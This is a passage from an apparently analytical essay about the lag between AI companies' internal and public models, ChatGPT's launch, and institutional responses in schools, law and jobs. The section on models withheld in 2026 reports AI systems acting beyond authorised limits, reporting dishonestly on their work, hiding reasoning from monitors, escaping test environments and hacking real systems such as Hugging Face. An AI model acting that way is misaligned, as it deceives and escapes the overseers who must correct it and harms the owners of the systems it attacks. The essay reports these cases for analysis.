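A 14-point step is four times as large as a 3.5-point step on Epoch AI's scale, but it could easily be more or less than four times as disruptive. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% range for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 runs from about 159 to 166, which is wider than a quarterly step.

The scale also measures what a model can do in tests, while social effects depend on how people use it. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and led the index for almost a year, a run that Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) called a record. During that time, an office could have gone from never having tried GPT-4 to depending on it every day without any change in the index.

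A third problem is that equal steps on a straight line can correspond to very unequal changes in what AI can do for someone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. When Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated, it used the logarithm of this length because that puts progress on a roughly straight line. Each step on such a line multiplies the length of the tasks. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes a researcher at a leading AI company who planned on task length doubling every four months. At that rate, a quarterly step makes the tasks about 1.7 times as long, and a yearly step makes them eight times as long. If a model can do one-hour tasks today, a manager could hand over somewhat longer tasks after the quarterly step,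 but a full day's work after the yearly one.

An average can also hide a large change in one ability. A startup founder in the same study described current models as "spiky", for instance very good at mathematics but much weaker at creative writing. A model that gained a few points overall might have improved a lot at hacking and hardly at all at anything a teacher would notice. The arithmetic still shows when steps get larger, but a particular institution can't use an index to work out how much it will have to change.

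### What lengthens the lag

Testing accounts for some of the lag. Field and colleagues note that OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before it released GPT-4, so some version of the model existed by about September 2022. Governments can add to the delay. According to the Internet Governance Project (2026), a 2026 American executive order set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them.

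Developers also have to build safeguards, such as programs called classifiers that screen a model's conversations for misuse, and turn the model into a product. Patel says the product work includes designing the interface, securing the copies that run on partners' cloud computers, dealing with lawyers and the press, and training the model to do things that customers want but AI researchers don't need, such as making PowerPoint slides.

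Field and colleagues found that researchers most often expected companies to keep research-capable models to themselves because releasing them would speed up competitors. Another common reason was computing power, since chips being used to serve customers can't run experiments. One former company researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing might do the work of $1 million in researchers' salaries.

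Developers may also fear that rivals will use their models' answers to train cheaper models, a technique called distillation. A PhD student in the study expected companies to respond by keeping their largest models private and selling cheaper models distilled from them. The public would then still get frequent releases, but these would reveal very little about the models kept private.

These causes affect public steps differently. A test that always takes 30 days delays every model equally, so the steps stay the same size. But a developer that waits until its safeguards are good enough can't know how long it will wait. The lag grows until somebody solves the problem, and then may shrink suddenly. It can also shrink suddenly when a rival independently discovers a secret the company has been guarding, or when a company that has held back needs money.

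Actual lags are hard to measure because developers usually announce when they release a model, not when they first had it. The available dates give minimums. OpenAI took nine months to release the full GPT-2 after announcing it, and at least six months to release GPT-4. GPT-6 Astra seems to have come out faster. OpenAI had introduced new safety practices because of that model by 19 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and released it in September. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was finding flaws in Firefox in April 2026, and Claude Fable 5, which Patel treats as the public counterpart of the Mythos models, followed on 9 June. The lag was at least five weeks, plus however long Anthropic had Mythos Preview before Mozilla did.

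These figures don't show lags getting longer. If anything, the recent minimums are shorter. But a lag listed as at least two weeks could really be several months, and the figures leave out unreleased models, which would show the longest lags.

### Whether the gap will widen

Patel expects the gap to widen even if companies simply follow their incentives. He thinks releasing the best models will increasingly slow a company's research. Staff who prepare a model for the public aren't using it to build the next one, and each lost week will matter more as AI takes over AI research and speeds it up. Releases may also become unpopular. Patel thinks AI is a year or two away from doing some office jobs from start to finish. If each new model then put another group of people out of work, a company might fear government intervention and prefer to improve its models in private.

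Meanwhile, Patel expects the benefits of release to fall, because a company would earn much more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by selling somewhat more access to today's models. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes his supporting figures, which come from a leaked letter by the investment firm Situational Awareness. The letter estimates that Anthropic itself accounts for roughly a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026, and that more than 70% of the company's computing goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude. Patel concludes that such companies are really in the business of recursive self-improvement and "happen to be serving users on the way".

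The figures fit his argument but don't prove it. They are one investor's estimates, and a company can use more of its own model without delaying the next one's release. Internal use might also grow because the models have become more useful to programmers, and AI companies employ many programmers.

Companies are also under a lot of pressure to release their models. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that people overrate the chance of companies keeping such models secret, because the companies have to raise perhaps another $20 billion every year and need to show investors growing revenue. Other participants pointed out that AI companies know little about most industries and would earn more by selling AI to people who know those industries. Close competition adds to the pressure. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz,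 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A company that holds back a better model for a year may lose its customers to rivals that have released an equally good one.

Investors may be more patient than this suggests. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning it announced delays to its next model. One morning is weak evidence, though, because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in breaking encryption had circulated over the weekend.

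Patel's argument is most convincing for a company that has a clear lead and enough money to do without new customers. It is weaker while several companies are close together and still raising funds. But half of his conclusion doesn't depend on incentives, because if AI research speeds up, the capability gap between internal and public models widens even if every company's release delay stays the same.

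Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and nonprofits. The interviewers asked them to suppose that AI systems could significantly accelerate AI research, then asked, "Will organizations deploy these AI models? Keep internal?" Twenty people gave answers clear enough to classify. Ten expected companies to keep the models internal, four expected a public release, and six gave mixed answers, for example that it would depend on the company. In the abstract, Field and colleagues report a higher figure, 17 of 25, for a looser prediction that companies or governments would increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research skills for internal use.

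The reasons on each side were fairly evenly matched. Protecting a competitive advantage came up in twelve interviews as a reason to keep a system internal, and scarce computing power came up in ten. Financial pressure came up in ten as a reason to release it, and possible government intervention in seven. One company researcher said the FBI would raid a developer that tried to keep such a system to itself.

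The study is better evidence of what insiders find plausible than of what will happen. The researchers didn't draw a random sample, most of the people they invited declined, and an AI model sorted the answers into categories. If two or three participants had answered differently, "internal" would have been a minority view. Still, the participants gave these answers about a year before the main cases of withholding in 2026, so they weren't just reacting to the news. In 17 of the 25 interviews, participants worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

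### The models withheld in 2026

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, just a month after GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna, but cancelled the release (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*). It had expected the new model to be much better at working without human help. But the company's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within the limits of what the user had authorised and one on reporting honestly what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

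The cancellation doesn't seem to have built up much unreleased progress, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Skipping a release lengthens T, but at Epoch AI's rate one extra month adds only a little over a point to the next step. Davis (2026), briefly summarising the *Wall Street Journal*'s report, wrote that OpenAI would use the same base model (the model before the later training that shapes its behaviour) for further research. If that is right, the public didn't get this version, but its underlying capabilities still contributed to the next one.

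Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had recently made a broader decision to pause the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the passage. The pause has a condition for ending but no end date, so it could make the lag grow for a while and then shrink suddenly. At Epoch AI's rate, each month of the pause adds about 1.2 points to the gap if Anthropic's internal models keep improving at the usual pace.

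They may not, because Anthropic has also slowed its internal work. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. CyberScoop described this as a six-week delay in releasing a model, but delaying only the release would leave the public further behind the developer, whereas delaying training holds the developer back too. If six weeks without pretraining stopped all progress at Anthropic, its internal models would end up about 1.6 points lower than otherwise. The real effect is probably smaller, because a company can keep improving its existing models.

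Anthropic also limited internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Earlier in the year, it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. It then moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Moving product engineers probably lengthens the release lag, because they get models ready for customers. Later in the year, Anthropic began moving more than 100 people out of the teams that build its models, which should slow internal progress instead.

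In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. But he thought that stopping AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable.

Mills (2026) gave the most direct report of a large gap between public and unreleased models in *AI employees sound alarm*, for the news site Axios. Citing more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, Mills reported that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. The sources said the models were hard or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some appeared to hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Employees were reportedly debating whether to keep future frontier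 models for internal use only, and some wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

Mills's sources were anonymous, and the report doesn't say how many employees shared the worry or how far ahead the models were. But neither company denied the gap when it replied. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

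If the sources are right, the gap is widening for a reason that gets little attention in Patel's account of incentives. A company may want to release its best model and have customers waiting for it, but still be unable to make it safe enough. Commercial pressure then shortens the lag only if the company lowers its standards, and several employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. That could produce the worst kind of sudden step, in which the public gets a much more capable model with safeguards its own developers consider inadequate.

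### Effects that arrive before the model

People can feel the effects of a hidden model long before they can use it. Mills gives two examples from mathematics. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce hundreds of other proofs. Anyone who read about the Riemann proof learned that AI had become extremely good at mathematics, and mathematicians could start to think about what that meant for their work. But, as with drugs designed by a hidden model, people could learn little from these results about what else the models could do.

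Restricted models have also had practical effects, such as the repairs to Firefox. Epoch AI reported in July 2026 that disclosures of software flaws had spiked after the arrival of Claude Mythos.

Harm can arrive in the same way. According to Mills, unreleased models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. CyberScoop reported that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies had escaped from internal testing environments over the summer, and that some had hacked into real systems. Because the models that attacked Hugging Face were not public, it could not test its defences against them beforehand. Its only warning came from weaker models already in use, and that warning was less useful the further those models lagged behind the hidden ones.

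## ChatGPT: what was sudden about it

ChatGPT suddenly introduced many people to this kind of AI, but it was not a clear case of hidden progress reaching the public all at once. OpenAI put the chatbot online on 30 November 2022, and a million people tried it within five days, most of whom had never used anything like it. However, OpenAI had already been selling access to similar models for more than two years, and it did not release GPT-4, the much stronger model it was keeping private, until March 2023.

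### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020. Developers had to apply for access, and OpenAI reviewed each app before it could go live. In its announcement, OpenAI (2020) called open-ended apps, which allow "frictionless generation of large amounts of customizable text via arbitrary prompts", especially easy to misuse. VentureBeat reported that access was free for the first two months and paid after that. When OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft in September, it said it had received tens of thousands of applications.

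By March 2021, tens of thousands of developers were building on GPT-3, more than 300 apps used it, and it was producing 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT-3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). OpenAI dropped the waiting list that November. The public mostly used GPT-3 through someone else's product, such as the search box of a news archive or a character in a virtual-reality story. Each product did one thing, so somebody who used the search box wouldn't have learned that the same model could write a school essay.

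Even developers found GPT-3 awkward to use because it continued whatever text it received. It might respond to a question with more questions, and developers often had to include several worked examples in a request to get a useful answer. OpenAI therefore trained versions to follow instructions, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank a model's answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, wrote that this training took less than 2% of the computing used for the original training. People preferred the answers of an instruction-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI sold such models to developers during 2022.

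OpenAI finished training a newer base model, GPT-3.5, in early 2022. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the work on ChatGPT, told Patel in 2024 that his team spent most of that year turning GPT-3.5 into a conversational assistant. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before it released ChatGPT. According to the *GPT-4 System Card*, the company began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 that month and eventually engaged more than 50. For about seven months, nobody outside OpenAI had access to GPT-4 except these experts and some business partners.

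ChatGPT was free, and anyone who signed up could use it. Two people told the *New York Times* that it had more than 30 million users two months after its launch. The better-known figure of 100 million, which Teo repeats in *ChatGPT just turned one*, comes from the analytics firm Similarweb. The programmer Simon Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, trusts the lower number more because Similarweb estimates traffic partly from browser extensions. Even 30 million is at least 300 times the number of developers who were building on GPT-3 in 2021.

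GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023. OpenAI offered it to paying ChatGPT users and started a waiting list for developers, but didn't say how many people this included. Some people had already used GPT-4 without knowing it, because Microsoft had put an early version into its Bing search engine in February.

### Had OpenAI stored up the progress?

If unreleased progress caused the shock, ChatGPT should have been able to do things that outsiders couldn't get from any earlier model. The people who built it should also have expected a big reaction, since they would have known how far ahead they were.

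Some progress had built up before the public saw it, since about ten months passed between the end of GPT-3.5's training and ChatGPT's launch. But developers had much of the capability sooner. When ChatGPT came out, VentureBeat described it as part of a GPT-3.5 series and compared davinci-003, another new model, with davinci-002, which developers already had. Leike said in 2023 that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year. His colleague Liam Fedus explained the quiet launch in similar terms in MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*: "We didn't want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance."

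Patel asked Schulman whether anybody could have made ChatGPT with the tools OpenAI sold. "Not exactly," Schulman replied. With permission to fine-tune GPT-3.5, an outside company could have made something "decently close", but only after several rounds of people correcting the model's answers and retraining it. Adding a chat window to an instruction-trained model that OpenAI had released shortly before would also have come fairly close. That model wrote good poetry but was less accurate than ChatGPT about facts and about its own limits.

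ChatGPT was better than what developers already had, but a determined startup could probably have closed the gap. The gap doesn't seem large enough to explain why millions of people suddenly wanted ChatGPT.

Anthropic's first Claude is a purer case of progress held back from release. Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it had trained the model in the spring of 2022 and had used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it didn't want to speed up AI development by showing what the model could do. It began to deploy Claude after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. If that first Claude was roughly as good as ChatGPT, people could have used a capable chatbot some months earlier, when fewer companies were competing to build one. Anthropic's restraint may well have been right, but it gave the public no time to prepare, because hardly anyone outside the company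 knew about the model.

### Did the chat window make the difference?

The interface explanation fits the history better. If it is right, people would react strongly to a model that was much easier to use, even if it was only slightly better than those already on sale. OpenAI (2022) emphasised the "accessible interface" in its launch announcement, and Schulman told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley in 2023 that ChatGPT caught on because people found it easier to use than earlier models of similar quality.

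A free chat window wasn't enough by itself, though. Meta had put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 online for Americans in August 2022, and it caused no comparable excitement. Schulman thought ChatGPT was also "maybe slightly above threshold" in how rarely it made things up. If there is such a threshold, a small improvement in a model can greatly increase the number of people who find it worth using. That is another reason not to use test scores to judge how big a step a release is for the public.

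Changes to the model itself also made it easier to use. Schulman told Patel that the people who rated answers had found the older task, completing a text in a helpful way, confusing. With chat, they already had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should talk, so their ratings became more consistent, and so did the model's behaviour. Whether this counts as new capability depends on the measure. GPT-4's base version did as well on multiple-choice exam questions as the version trained on human feedback. But a teacher who wanted a lesson plan would have noticed an enormous difference between a model that writes one when asked and a model that needs a page of examples first.

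### Did attention feed on itself?

A small private trial was a poor guide to the public's reaction to ChatGPT, and use kept growing without any large improvement in the model. Both would be expected if the excitement came largely from people seeing one another use it.

OpenAI had tested the chatbot on perhaps 30 or 40 friends and family members. They "basically liked it, but no one really raved about it," Schulman told Manke. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Kahn (2023) in *The inside story of ChatGPT* that this was because the testers weren't sure what they were supposed to talk to it about. But Fedus recalled in The Verge (2024) that about 10% of an early test group used the chatbot every day, and that two friends who ran companies talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. If this was the group Schulman described, 10% is three or four people.

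The public launch solved the testers' problem because users posted screenshots of their conversations and other people copied the ideas. Schulman, who watched this on Twitter, called it a positive feedback effect in which people show each other how to use the chatbot. Within a day, according to Kahn, people had used it to debug software, write a recipe for chocolate-chip cookies and answer medical questions. Between the first week and the end of January, the number of users grew about thirtyfold, although OpenAI made only modest updates to the model.

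Popularity that spreads through imitation is very hard to predict or even to explain afterwards. "Like, honestly, we don't understand. We don't know," Leike said of the chatbot's popularity, in a remark that Futurism used as a headline. Imitation can't be a complete explanation, because people also need something worth sharing. Most likely, conversational training and a free website made an existing capability usable by everyone, and imitation turned a popular product into a worldwide event. Earlier progress helped make the model capable enough to be useful, but without the website, a similar model would probably have continued to impress mainly developers.

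### What OpenAI's own people expected

Hardly anyone at OpenAI expected the reaction to ChatGPT. Some employees bet on how many people would use it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an article in *The Atlantic* that Willison (2023) quotes. Many others, including people who worked on safety, didn't realise it had launched. Altman told an audience in January 2023 that he would have expected "one order of magnitude less of everything".

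Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board at the time, said in 2024 that nobody had told the board about ChatGPT in advance and that it learned of the release on Twitter. Altman said he disagreed with her recollection.

The decision to launch was hurried too. OpenAI had set the chatbot aside for a while to try building expert assistants for particular professions, but it lacked the data to train them. It then released ChatGPT "almost as a Hail Mary", in Kahn's paraphrase of Brockman. According to an account quoted by Willison (2025), image generators such as Stable Diffusion had already set off an AI boom. The *New York Times* reported that OpenAI mainly wanted to avoid being upstaged. After Schulman made the final decision, the team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans and released the chatbot in two weeks.

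OpenAI nevertheless described the launch as "the latest step" in its iterative deployment. In the announcement, it wrote about user feedback and lessons for later systems, which benefit the developer. It didn't mention giving schools, employers or governments time to adapt, and it had little reason to think about them because it expected at most 100,000 users.

Schulman told Manke that nobody at OpenAI was very enthusiastic about ChatGPT because the company already had GPT-4, a "much stronger, much smarter model". Sandhini Agarwal, who works on policy at OpenAI, said, "We work on these models so much, we forget how surprising they can be." OpenAI's staff were comparing ChatGPT with a model the public had never seen, while the public was comparing it with the clumsy chatbots on customer-service websites. A large gap between a company's internal models and its public ones can therefore mislead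 the developer as well as the public. A company that tries to release models in small steps needs to know how large each step will seem to the public, and its own researchers may be among the people least able to judge that.

The gap may even have delayed ChatGPT. Schulman told Patel that after the first instruction-trained versions of GPT-4 impressed everyone, "people forgot about chat for a little while."

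### The model that OpenAI did hold back

GPT-4 was the main progress hidden from the public in late 2022. The table shows some of the results in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) for GPT-4 and for GPT-3.5, the kind of model behind the original ChatGPT. Percentiles compare the models with human test-takers.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated US bar exam | about 10th percentile | about 90th percentile |
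| US law school admission test | about 40th percentile | about 88th percentile |
| US biology olympiad, semifinal | 31st–33rd percentile | 99th–100th percentile |
| Advanced school calculus (graded 1 to 5) | 1 | 4 |
| Advanced school English literature (graded 1 to 5) | 2 | 2 |
| Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| Short programming tasks | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| Hard programming puzzles | 0 of 45 | 3 of 45 |

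OpenAI ran the exams on the finished GPT-4, so the scores don't exactly describe the model it had when ChatGPT came out. They are probably close, because OpenAI found that GPT-4's ability at exams came mainly from its initial training, which ended in August. So while newspapers were testing whether ChatGPT could pass exams, OpenAI had a model that could have beaten most human candidates.

OpenAI didn't yet have a product it could sensibly release. Schulman recalled that the early GPT-4 occasionally gave amazing answers but also made up a lot and was sometimes "pretty unhinged". OpenAI used data from ChatGPT, among other models, to reduce these errors. In the company's own tests, the released GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 at avoiding invented facts about the world, and 29 points higher at sticking to a text it was given. Some of the seven-month lag therefore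 went into making GPT-4 usable, and the public helped by using its weaker predecessor.

Releasing ChatGPT first made GPT-4's arrival less sudden. By March, millions of people knew what a chatbot could do and had caught one inventing facts. They had also heard that a stronger model was coming, because rumours about GPT-4 were circulating on the day ChatGPT came out and Kahn reported in January that OpenAI was testing it. GPT-4 was therefore an improvement to something familiar. When OpenAI showed raters pairs of answers to real users' requests, they preferred GPT-4's answer 70% of the time, so on nearly a third of requests the older model's answer was at least as good in their view. If OpenAI had made GPT-4 its first free chatbot, people would have had to adjust to chatbots and to GPT-4's greater ability at the same time.

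But ChatGPT also compressed the timetable. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 finished training six or seven months apart but reached the public only three and a half months apart, because the lag between training and release fell from about ten months to seven. A university that wrote rules about ChatGPT in January had to reconsider them in March. GPT-4 also reached the enormous audience that ChatGPT had gathered, while competitors were hurrying to catch up. On balance, releasing the weaker model first still seems to have helped, because 15 weeks with it gave people more warning than they would otherwise have had. It would have helped more if the chatbot had come out in the summer of 2022.

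OpenAI learned that it couldn't keep a launch small by describing it modestly. It released ChatGPT as a "low-key research preview", a phrase that employees later printed on laptop stickers. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI wrote that recent releases had shown the limits of quiet communication, especially when a new capability is accessible.

### Would more frequent releases have helped?

A year later Altman suggested that OpenAI had not been gradual enough. In March 2024 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether there would be more leaps like ChatGPT. Altman answered that progress felt "pretty continuous" to him, and Fridman said that it didn't look that way from outside. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, Altman defended iterative deployment, saying that "AI and surprise don't go together", but he took Fridman's reaction as a sign that OpenAI was "somehow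 missing the mark". He said OpenAI's goal was "not to have shock updates to the world" and that perhaps it should release GPT-5 differently.

He repeated the idea to students at Stanford in a talk published that May, Stanford eCorner's *Responsible AI Deployment* (2024). He said that OpenAI used to be able to release a major update every couple of years, but that more capable models would require it to "deploy even more iteratively". His reasons were somewhat different this time. He wanted closer feedback on how people use the models, and a better way for everyone affected to negotiate the rules. He did not know how to deploy this way on either occasion. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that leaps of this kind call for more incremental releases, but called OpenAI's success in getting the world to pay attention a double-edged sword.

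More frequent releases would have made the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 smaller, but they would have done little to make ChatGPT's arrival less sudden. Developers had already received a series of improved models between 2020 and 2022, and almost nobody else noticed. Altman told Fridman that OpenAI had "decided to talk about GPT-1, 2, 3, and 4" instead of building in secret, but until ChatGPT came out, most people's only exposure to the models was through such talk.

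This also complicates OpenAI's 2025 view that the release of ChatGPT was a "Rorschach test", in that people judged it by how they expected AI to progress. The technology behind ChatGPT had improved fairly smoothly, but the number of people using it jumped. Someone could fully accept OpenAI's account of continuous progress and still think that the release gave society a bad shock or started a dangerous race.

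Schools had about a day's notice that students could use AI to write their homework essays. Most teachers found out from ChatGPT, and Kahn reports that lots of students used it for their homework in its first 24 hours. A technically minded teacher could have discovered by 2021 that GPT-3 wrote passable essays, which would have given schools a year or more to think about it. OpenAI had put GPT-3 behind an application form and a programming interface without hiding what it could do, and had discouraged the kind of open-ended app that would have let the public see how general it was.

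OpenAI had good reasons for those limits. It feared spam and propaganda, and it could monitor a few hundred apps more closely than millions of users. But the limits delayed society's adaptation as well as misuse. A free, slow and obviously flawed GPT-3 chatbot in 2021 might have interested no one, or people might have laughed at its mistakes and dismissed the technology. However, it might also have introduced schools to machine-written homework while the quality was still poor.

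## How quickly institutions responded after ChatGPT

New York City blocked ChatGPT in its schools within two months of the launch and lifted the block less than five months later. The European Union could not enforce rules on the kind of model behind ChatGPT until 44 months after the launch. These times don't measure how well the responses worked, since an institution can react within weeks without protecting anyone.

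### Schools

New York City's school district, the largest in the United States, blocked ChatGPT on school networks and devices in January 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *NYC Public Schools Allow ChatGPT Use After 'Knee-Jerk' Ban* (2023). Fox News quoted a spokeswoman as saying that the chatbot could give quick answers but did not build "critical-thinking and problem-solving skills". Education Week (2023) reported that Los Angeles and other large districts also blocked the site. New York had added ChatGPT to a list of restricted websites that also included Netflix, Roblox and YouTube, and individual schools could still ask for access.

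The block was a poor way to prevent cheating, the main worry, because it worked only on the district's own networks and devices. A student at home could still have ChatGPT write an essay. The block also kept the chatbot out of lessons, where a teacher might have shown a class how often it got things wrong.

David Banks, New York City's schools chancellor, lifted the block on ChatGPT on 18 May. In *ChatGPT Caught NYC Schools Off Guard*, Banks (2023) admitted that the district hadn't been ready for the technology and said the district now wanted to embrace it. He promised materials for teachers and a shared collection of schools' findings. *180 Degree Turn* (Klein, 2023) reports that the district announced an Artificial Intelligence Policy Lab in October to guide its approach.

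The district didn't have a body to help work out a policy until ten months after the launch, and GPT-4 came out in between. The reversal was probably sensible, but neither the block nor its removal dealt with the underlying problem, which is that the mark on a take-home essay no longer shows what the student can do. Fixing that is far more work than blocking a website, because schools have to change how they assess students, for example by having them write in class or explain their work aloud, and then check whether students still learn as much.

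European law regulates the AI that schools use, such as software that marks students' work. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027, five years after ChatGPT's release, according to the National Law Review.

### Law

Italy's government responded fastest because it could use an existing law. In late March 2023, the Italian data protection authority accused OpenAI of unlawfully collecting users' data and failing to keep inappropriate material away from minors. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy. *Impact Evaluation on the European Privacy Laws governing generative-AI models* (2024) calls this the first government ban on ChatGPT over privacy. OpenAI made some changes and restored the service about four weeks later.

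A new law takes much longer, even when legislators have a head start. EU institutions had been working on the AI Act since 2021. *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes how the French government, while it chaired the Council (where member states negotiate), had proposed a definition of "general purpose AI" for systems that can do many kinds of task. On 6 December 2022, the Council of the EU (2022) adopted a position that included such systems. ChatGPT had been released only six days earlier, so it can't have been the reason for including them. The provisions were weak, though, because the Council postponed deciding how the requirements for high-risk AI would apply to general-purpose systems until after a consultation and an impact assessment.

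ChatGPT's rapid adoption by millions of people took European policymakers by surprise and led to significant changes in the EU's AI Act, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024). In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add safety and transparency provisions for generative AI and for foundation models, the large models on which other products run. The vote was 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the law firm K&L Gates' *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 9 December 2023 that gave general-purpose models a separate set of rules. The deal came about a year after ChatGPT's release, which is fast for the EU and would hardly have been possible without a bill already under negotiation.

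The EU's AI Act took effect slowly. It entered into force in August 2024, its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later, and the European Commission could enforce those duties only from 2 August 2026. Developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

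Enforcement of the EU AI Act has started on a small scale. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On 24 August the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

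The EU delayed other parts of the Act through an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for many high-risk uses of AI would have applied. These uses include education, employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. The rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices will now apply from August 2028.

The United States acted sooner and then reversed itself. On 30 October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release, President Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, and in December 2025 he signed an order against state regulation of AI. *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (The Markup, 2025) explains that California had the most to lose because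 it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives proposed a framework in June 2026 that would override state AI laws for three years.

Two days after Biden signed the 2023 order, Britain opened the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration about the risks of advanced AI. The summit's most lasting result is probably the institute Britain launched there, now called AISI. Its tests can give other institutions more time to prepare, but AISI can't make them use that time.

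### Jobs

For employment, the slowest step has been finding out whether anything has happened.

In October 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release, the Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* found no sign that workers' exposure to AI was related to changes in employment or unemployment. The mix of occupations in the US was changing slightly faster than in the past, but this had begun before AI was common at work. Yale researchers reached much the same conclusion in June 2026, when they compared AI's spread with that of computers in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

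Payroll records give a different picture of young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used ADP payroll records on millions of American workers up to June 2026 to compare employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI, separately by age. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the more exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap among young workers had widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025.

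The two results conflict less than they seem to. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no widespread job losses across the economy. If young people in exposed occupations would normally hold 20 of every 1,000 jobs, a 19% shortfall would amount to about four jobs in every 1,000. That could easily go undetected in a study of the whole labour market, especially if employers hired experienced people instead.

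They disagree about AI's role in the decline. Employment in programming or customer service can also fall because interest rates are high or companies are undoing a hiring spree. Fortune (2026) notes that the first version of the payroll study found the decline even after controlling for other economic shocks, but that critics objected immediately. The comparison with less exposed occupations helps only if employment in both groups would have followed the same path without AI. The steady widening of the gap fits AI somewhat better than a single shock, since the effect of a hiring correction would probably fade, but it doesn't prove that AI is the cause.

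The main institutional response so far has been better measurement. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), which Brynjolfsson directs, now publishes a monthly dashboard with ADP that tracks employment by age and exposure to AI. He wants society to be able to "shape this transformation, not merely react to it". Even if AI caused the gap, researchers took 33 months to document it, and policymakers can still choose between two respectable analyses in deciding whether to act.

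### Elections

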